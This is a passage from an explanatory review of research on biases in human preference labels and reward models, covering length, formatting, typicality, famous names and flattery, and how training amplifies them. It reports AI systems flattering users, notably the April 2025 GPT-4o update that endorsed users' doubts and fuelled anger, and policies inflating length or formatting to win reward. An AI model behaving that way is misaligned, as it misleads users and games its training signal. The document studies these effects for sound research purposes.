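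People prefer longer answers only up to a point. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and model judges in several languages, people slightly favoured the longer of two answers. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. Hosking's crowdworkers also gave higher scores to longer texts, up to the point where repetition became a problem.

The most direct experiment on length is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had instructed the model to produce excellent, good or intermediate work, and the lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That version was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer one would have scored almost perfectly.

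Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the weaker work to be longer than the excellent version, which they left unchanged. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. They chose the excellent work 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, suppose that being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent version's share of the votes, that being shorter subtracts the same amount, and that all its other merits add Q. Then

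50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. At equal lengths the excellent work would win 57% of the time, and about two-thirds of its original advantage would have come from length.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, which the calculation would count as length. But the original comparisons suggest that the lawyers tended to simply pick the longer version. The better version won 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest. Lawyers who valued the additional analysis would probably have responded more to 2,000 extra words than to 200, whereas simply picking the longer version would give the same result either way. The drop also seems to reflect more than one or two lawyers' habits,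 since it remained when the researchers repeatedly resampled the twelve lawyers, although its size varied from 11 to 41 points.

Clinicians show a milder version of the pattern. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on answers to medical questions. Winning answers were generally longer. The clinicians also scored the answers on several criteria, and length, clarity and completeness together predicted their votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 versus 0.55 on a measure of fit where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

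That comparison is less worrying than it sounds, because clarity and completeness are real merits and the two groups of features overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.73. The clinicians rarely voted against their own judgement. They chose the answer they had scored lower for accuracy in 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had scored lower for harmlessness in 4.0%. In another 37%, the two answers had equal accuracy scores, so accuracy could not decide the vote and presentation could have more influence. This fits the earlier argument that a shared bias matters most when answers are about equally good.

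The figures are reassuring only if the clinicians noticed the errors. Each clinician gave both the vote and the scores, so one who was impressed by an answer may have scored it as accurate for that reason. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this effect when they showed crowdworkers answers written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

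In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group of raters read pairs of answers to 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, while another group heard a computer voice speak the same answers. The 94 raters were Americans recruited through Prolific. Both groups gave longer answers higher scores, but the same increase in length raised scores by 4.9 points out of 100 among readers and 3.5 among listeners. Because the content was identical, this difference suggests that part of readers' preference for longer answers comes from how text looks on a page. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the 3.5-point increase among listeners could reflect either bias or better answers.

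The two groups agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Much of the disagreement may be noise, since only about nine people in each group rated each answer.

### Layout

Evidence about headings, bullet points and emojis is much weaker. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of one model, with and without web search, on the general Arena site. Visitors who wanted help editing or processing text tended to prefer the version without search, which often used lists and headings. But chance could explain the result, and the two versions differed in more than layout. Format was one of the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, so people care about it but don't all want the same thing.

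Termignon and colleagues suspect that style sways votes on the French government's compar:IA site and add that some visitors may not read both answers carefully, but they do not report how often long, confident or emoji-filled answers win. The site also does not collect visitors' ages, jobs or education, so nobody can tell whether a preference reflects the general public or the students who make up much of its audience.

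None of these datasets compares the same words with and without headings. Any estimate of how much layout alone affects ratings is a guess until someone runs that test on human raters.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also like an answer because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gave early evidence of this. In human preference data, answers that matched the user's views could be preferred even when they were no more truthful.

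More recent experiments test people's reactions directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read about a personal conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, followed by an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or did not. Another 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9% higher. The experiments could not hold content fixed, because the advice itself changed.

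Not everyone prefers a flattering assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

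People may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 398 people from Prolific to one of four versions of the same model, to discuss policy or get feedback on an email. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two versions instructed to flatter did no better than the ordinary model. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so added flattery may have had little room to improve its ratings.

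### Expertise, time and fact-checking

The evidence that hiring experts, giving raters more time or telling them to check facts helps is weaker than the evidence that raters reward confidence, length and formatting.

The studies of lawyers and clinicians show that expertise alone doesn't remove the preference for length. Expertise may reduce it, but neither study included laypeople for comparison. Where experts have done better than a crowd, they usually had other advantages. Hosking and colleagues were checking texts for their own research, so they had good reason to be careful. The Berkeley students who checked Chatbot Arena votes could use search engines and spent several minutes on each contest.

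Many raters work faster than that. Hosking's crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking two texts for several kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents, though they were allowed 20. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been this fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. In Broukhim's experiment, listeners spent 136 seconds on each pair, compared with 79 for readers, and the listeners cared less about length. But listening differs from reading in other ways, and none of these studies randomly assigned raters different amounts of time.

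Raters who can check facts may still misjudge answers if they have little reason to check. In Hosking's study, crowdworkers were instructed to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors that the researchers found. The answers in Search Arena cited sources, but voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones.

Asking raters to check a text for specific errors before they give it an overall score may help a little. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from people who had just done this with scores from people who had not. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely, perhaps because the checklist drew their attention to faults they would otherwise have ignored. But the same group also marked the errors, so its scores may have matched them better simply because each person's score and error marks reflected the same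 opinion of the text.

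## Do raters and reward models favour the famous and familiar?

An answer can be familiar because of its wording or because of the names in it. "Mantua is a must-see for art lovers" uses a stock phrase about a lesser-known city, while in an unusually worded sentence about Florence, only the name is familiar. There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer familiar wording, though they may have sound reasons for it. There is much less evidence on famous names, and nearly all of it comes from tests of models, not people.

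### Familiar wording in human ratings

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and they find easy-to-read statements more believable. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues use these findings to argue that raters have the typicality bias described earlier.

To measure how conventional a text is, they used base models. A base model is a language model that has completed only pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. It gives ordinary phrases a high probability and surprising ones a low probability. Zhang and colleagues then wrote the reward for an answer y as

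r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y) is the base model's probability of producing it, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect how answers to the same prompt compare. If α is zero, raters give no extra credit for typical wording.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. Their measure of typicality was the average log-probability per token. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)

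The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both had a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer one standard deviation more typical than an equally correct rival would win about 59% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49. But typicality varied more in those pairs, so an answer with a lead of one standard deviation would win about 64% of the time.

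When two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may still be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to find it more helpful. Zhang and colleagues also do not report a control for length. A base model uses earlier words to predict later ones, so longer texts often have a higher average probability per token. Part of the apparent preference for typical text may therefore be the well-known preference for long answers.

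They looked for the same pattern in four more datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was also the more probable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings to adjust for, and good answers may be more probable simply because they are good. Also, GPT-4 supplied the labels for one dataset, and another mixed labels from people and models.

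### How typicality narrows a model's answers

If α is positive, training on these preferences makes the policy favour answers that were already common. As explained earlier, the typicality term raises each answer's starting probability to a higher power in the ideal trained policy, because exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). With the base model as the starting model, the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

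The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and ε disappears because it multiplies every answer's probability by the same amount. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, only the first factor varies, so the most common answer gains at the expense of the others. If the starting model produces three equally good coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, γ = 2 changes the shares to 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ = 5, the most common joke's share rises to 92%.

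The measured values of α cannot be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If every answer is 200 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the whole answer's log-probability, so at β = 0.1, γ is 1.03, not 6.7. For 20-token jokes, γ is 1.29.

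Even a γ of 1.03 can matter, because long answers differ enormously in probability. If a 200-token answer's log-probability is higher than another's by 0.6 per token, about one standard deviation in the matched pairs, the bias multiplies its odds by about 30. HelpSteer therefore supports the direction of the argument, but the amount of narrowing depends on β and the kind of answer.

Supervised fine-tuning, as well as preference labels, may cause narrowing. Developers usually do this stage before preference training, to teach a base model to imitate example answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute much of the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning and find that the loss gets worse in larger models.

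### Do trained judges prefer predictable text?

If preference labels teach models to prefer typical text, a model should prefer it more strongly after training on them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote short stories and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and adjusted for length.

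Here, a story is more predictable if a base model assigns its words a higher probability. The table shows how much more predictable each stage's stories became to the other family's base model. It also shows how far each judge leaned towards the more predictable story in an average pair when asked which was better. A negative figure means the judge leaned towards the less predictable one.

| Model and stage | Change in surprise of its stories | Lean towards the more predictable story |
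|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | – | 2.3 points |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | 1.9 points |
| OLMo-2, DPO | −7.0% | 2.6 points |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | 2.8 points |
| Zephyr, base | – | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr, DPO | −24.0% | −2.5 points |

The stories became more predictable, but by this measure nearly all of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before either model family had trained on preference pairs. The judges' preferences barely changed. OLMo-2 slightly favoured predictable stories from the start, and this was the only preference in the table that chance could not easily explain.

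The test had only ten writing prompts, so it could have missed a modest change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that a judge's lean could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair, which would roughly double OLMo-2's original lean. The stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so they differed in more than predictability. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of predictability in a follow-up, but their methods of making stories less predictable also ruined some of the stories.

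These judges are small language models, and a reward model trained on human labels might behave differently. Training had clearer effects on other aspects of their judgments. The trained judges became more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories, and unreliable when asked which story was more creative. One of them preferred a scrambled version of a story to the original 87% of the time.

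### Common words in reward models

Christian and colleagues (2025) tested ten public reward models more directly. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as a possible answer. They then compared the scores with how often each word appears in English.

Common words tended to score higher, but common English words also tend to be positive. A reward model that correctly scores "love" above "misery" as the best thing ever will therefore seem to favour common words. The researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for how positive or negative each word is.

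| Question | Models that scored common words higher | After adjusting for positive and negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The adjustment removed most of the effect for "best", although "greatest" means nearly the same thing. The effect persisted in most of the models only for "worst". A general preference for common words should appear more evenly, so the evidence for it is mixed. There are also exceptions, such as one model that gave some of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

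Where the effect appears, Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining. A reward model starts from a language model that has learned to assign higher probability to common words, and some of that tendency may carry over into the reward scores even if the labels did not favour common words.

The researchers also compared the ten models with about 1.8 million votes by 12,515 people on Eloeverything, a website that shows visitors two things with Wikipedia pages and asks which they rank higher. On average, a reward model and the voters put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The voters ranked "Universe" first, whereas the models placed it 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first.

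The models' agreement with one another suggests that they share tastes that these voters do not. But the models did not train on these votes, and the voters saw pictures and may have understood the question differently. The comparison also does not show whether more famous items get more votes. Researchers could check this fairly easily by comparing each item's success with how many people read its Wikipedia page.

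### Famous names in human labels

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether fame affects preference labels. In such an experiment, raters would choose between two answers that meet a request equally well, one with a famous name and one with an obscure name. Bettors' attachment to popular teams makes it plausible that raters would prefer the famous answer, but does not show that they do.

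The closest evidence comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They trained a program to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how it affected an answer's chance of being preferred. In Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences, answers that recommended "off-the-beaten-path options" had a win rate seven percentage points lower, after controlling for answer length.

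This is close to the choice between Mantua and Florence. If the two answers are otherwise equal, a seven-point difference means the better-known option wins about 53.5% of the time. A reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.14, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the famous option by about four.

However, the result is only a correlation. Out-of-the-way places may be harder to reach, or the people asking may not have wanted them. Movva and colleagues found a much larger penalty of 34 points for answers that emphasised sustainability. They attribute it mainly to prompts where sustainability was irrelevant, since three-quarters of the raters were politically in the centre or on the left and probably did not object to sustainability itself. Raters may have marked down obscure suggestions for a similar reason. The penalty for obscure suggestions was also small compared with other effects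 in the same dataset, such as the 17-point gain for answers that emphasised practical steps over general advice about mindset.

### Famous names in models' judgements

Researchers have run more controlled tests on language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model assess business models and added a sentence to the prompt naming the backer as Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person called Saeid Kazemi. The famous names changed the assessments by 12–13 percentage points. An investor's support can be evidence about a business, so some effect may be reasonable, but the task was to judge the business model itself.

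Fame can also distort answers to factual questions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models often don't use figures they have learned when comparing two things, such as two cities by population. It lists popularity as one of three biases that may influence the choice instead.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. In one question, a model chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. The researchers changed only the three wrong options in each question and measured fame by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the percentage of right answers on one of their four question sets.

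| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | Wrong options all more famous | Wrong options all less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options barely affected the small models, and Gemma did better with them. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name with little connection to the question can be easy to rule out. The two larger models, both from 2025, did worse when the wrong options were famous and slightly better when the right option was, which is what we would expect from a fame bias.

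The paper's main result is a strong negative correlation between a choice's popularity and its correctness, averaging −0.86 on these questions when every wrong option was more famous than the right one. Much of this correlation comes from the test's design, so the changes in accuracy are better evidence. Because the right answer is always the least famous option, even a model that guessed at random would tend to be right when it picked an obscure name and wrong when it picked a famous one.

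In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the right answer 11% of the time and the famous name 34% of the time. That leaves about 27% for each obscure name, so the famous name had only a modest advantage. The models' main problem was that they rarely rejected all three names.

Pretraining seems to give models a good sense of what is famous. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied the OLMo models, whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are all public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products were mentioned in that text, then asked two of the models to pick the more popular name from pairs. The resulting rankings correlated with the number of mentions at 0.74 for the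 smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one.

Those correlations are high partly because the researchers chose only very common and very rare names. Among the rare names, the correlations fell to about 0.3. The correlation with Wikipedia page views was even lower, at 0.1, so the models' judgements of fame seem to follow their training text more closely than public interest. But the models were asked which name was more popular, and a model could answer that well without rating the popular option as better.

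### When models pass over the market leader

Brand recommendations are a strong counterexample to a general fame bias. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product and service categories. The models usually named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick a favourite. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, including search engines (from Google to DuckDuckGo) and browsers (from Chrome to Firefox).

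Some of the new favourites were also well known. Apple replaced Dell among laptops, for example, and 16 categories kept the same leader. When the brand the models had first named appeared in their own lists of recommendations, they picked it 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected from a random choice. Parikh also cites Chu and Hou (2026), who found that well-known brands win when products have identical specifications. Models may therefore favour famous brands when the options are otherwise equal, but still recommend a specialist brand when they associate it with quality.

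To find where these recommendations come from, Parikh examined three models with public checkpoints from each training stage. Each checkpoint chose from a short list that included the market leader and the brand most models picked. The table shows how often each checkpoint favoured that brand over the market leader.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
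| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Preference training moved all three away from the market leaders, although the base models already leaned slightly that way. Given the prompt "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tulu's base model wrote Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. For "A well-known web browser is", it wrote Chrome in 10. It had apparently learned from its training text that people recommend different brands from the ones they call famous.

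The preference data barely mentioned these brands. Among 260,000 pairs used to train OLMo 3, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer to a relevant request named the model's chosen brand first, and one in which the rejected answer did. Preference training also changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The models seem to have learned a general preference from other comparisons and applied it to shoes and sauces.

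That taste did not come from human raters. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu. For OLMo 3, a language model judged half of the pairs, and in the other half a larger model's answer was assumed to be better than a much smaller model's. When Tulu's base model and GPT-4o favoured different brands, preference training moved Tulu about eight points towards GPT-4o's choice. Parikh used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, so this is only a rough test. The study shows that preference training can reduce how much a model favours famous names, but human labels might have had the opposite effect.

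### Labels or pretraining?

A finished model's bias towards famous names could come from its labels, its pretraining or both. Pretraining is a plausible source because reward models keep some of the biases of the language models they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and friendship. The researchers found the same difference in the base models before any preference training.

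The gap narrowed as the researchers added preference data, but closing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. These results concern values, and a preference for famous names might be easier or harder to change. Still, a developer who trains a reward model on 10,000 unbiased labels could plausibly end up with some fame bias from pretraining.

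Labels can also matter, since preference training changed the brands that Parikh's models picked. The size of the effect is unknown for human labels, though. HelpSteer shows that raters favour typical wording, and Community Alignment suggests that they slightly prefer well-known suggestions, but neither result comes from comparing a model before and after training on those labels.

Such a comparison would need a model with public copies from each training stage and public human labels. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all the human preference data used to train it. Developers with their own human labels could run the test privately by training one reward model on those labels and another on labels balanced so that famous and obscure names win equally often when the answers are equally good.

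## Do reward models reduce or enlarge the bias in their labels?

Researchers have come closer to a before-and-after comparison for length, layout, jargon and flattery than for famous names. The first four are easier to study because an editor can, for example, add or remove a bulleted list without changing the facts in an answer.

The reward model may weight such a feature more heavily than the raters did, and training can then further strengthen the policy's preference for it.

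### Edited answers judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of four public reward models with those of people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The features were length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

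GPT-4o made each pair by rewriting an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's editing would affect both sides. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority's choice. Raters from Prolific judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required knowledge of language research.

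The study's two main measures are skew, the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version gets the higher score, and miscalibration, the share in which the reward model and the human majority pick different answers. If people and a reward model each picked the longer answer in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both would have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration would be 100%.

The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. They favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. For structure, such as lists, they contradicted the majority in only about 13% of cases, because they scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time and the human majority chose it about as often.

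Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They were unanimous on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, so the models' preference for vague answers is better established than their preference for long ones.

### Did the reward models enlarge anything?

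All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

Skew counts only which answer scored higher, not by how much, so the difference between 65.5% in the labels and 89.5% in the reward models does not show that training enlarged the bias. A reward model that copied the labels exactly would give structure a lead of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. In pairs that were otherwise equal, it would score the structured answer higher every time, for a skew of 100%. By that standard, the models' preference for structure is no stronger than the labels would justify, and their skew of 47.5% for jargon is weaker.

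The models' preferences for the other features are harder to attribute to the training data. Length and vagueness were about as weakly associated with the preferred answer in that data as they were among the people who judged the edited pairs, yet the reward models favoured both. Across all five features, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

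The extra preference may come from pretraining, which also gives reward models some of their values. The models may also be unable to distinguish padding from detail. GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the answers and change nothing else, so the added words were mostly padding, whereas a long answer in ordinary data often contains more information.

Three language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it no more often than people did.

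### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more edited answers. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. In the jargon pairs, for example, the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was full of technical terms. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them, in two cases with some ordinary pairs mixed in.

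Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The results varied greatly by feature. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
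|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. For structure and sycophancy, they may have got slightly worse, because they had been no more skewed than people before retraining. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they could train a reward model to score lists lower but not to distinguish useful lists from unhelpful ones.

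### A hundred biased pairs

In an earlier experiment, reported in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how little biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with 71,600 preference pairs that contained no bold text or lists. They trained one reward model on these pairs alone and others on the same pairs plus a small number in which only the preferred answer used bold text or lists. They tested each model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for this formatting.

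The reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time without the extra pairs. Adding 0.14% of biased data, or about 100 pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.14% had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 57.5% to 61%, but adding 0.7% raised it to 88%.

These doses were so effective partly because the researchers had removed every other example of the format, leaving the reward model only 100 pairs from which to learn about lists. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of pairs contain lists, and some of the lists lose, so a hundred careless labels would have much less influence. The experiment is more relevant to rare features, such as an obscure format or an unusual turn of phrase, which may appear in only a few hundred pairs.

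Best-of-n selection then passed the bias on to the answers. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest because selection is limited to answers the language model already writes.

### From the reward model to the policy

Training the policy can have much larger effects. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a policy learned to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model based on human preferences. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the policy's summaries doubled in length. The policy also copied twice as much text from the posts, although the preference for copied text in the labels was only slight.

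In the same study, a chat assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected answers. The labels therefore showed no visible bias toward lists that the reward models could have enlarged, and a developer who checked only the preference data would have missed the problem. The researchers think the policy had begun to produce answers unlike those in the labeled data, where the reward models extrapolated badly. Averaging five reward models did not prevent this, because all five made the same mistake.

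Newer models still show this growth in length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning against a reward model made Qwen3-8B's answers longer. Some of the extra text might have been useful, but scaling down the reward for long answers gave the same gains in reward with far fewer tokens.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured how much training enlarged a bias of known size. They signed each answer with a first name that suggested the writer's gender and race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured some signatures over others. If two answers were equally good, the one with a favoured signature would win about 73% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1). DPO raised the policy's use of favoured signatures from 50% to 96% (odds of 24 to 1).

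Ferrara and colleagues also trained policies on the human labels in MultiPref. DPO lengthened the answers of both models they tried, which had 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the signatures are, but nobody knows how much of the extra length the raters would have found useful.

The training method also matters. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with added biases towards bold text and lists to train the same starting model in three ways. In ordinary DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers and the reward model's scores determined which won. Iterative DPO repeated this process over three rounds, each using answers from the latest version of the model. The third method was PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

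| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% |
| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |

One round of DPO used as many prompts as the three shorter rounds combined, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference. If bold text scores well, a policy that trains on its own latest answers can start to use more of it and be rewarded for it again in the next round.

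### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a commercial model becoming too agreeable involved a change in how its developer used feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

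OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

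A small change in weights can reverse a preference even if the bias in users' ratings stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 1.0 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.2. If they have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the first set of weights multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 7, and the second multiplies the odds of the flattering one by almost 3.

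Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that could delay a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and released it largely because of their reaction.

That trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model was evaluated partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the trial. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour, even when users' ratings are good.

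Thumbs ratings may favor agreement more than ordinary preference labels do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do, than when they judge answers to someone else's. A user with a mistaken belief may well approve of an answer that repeats it.

OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and it called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In both accounts, the weighting of the feedback matters at least as much as the bias in it, but outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

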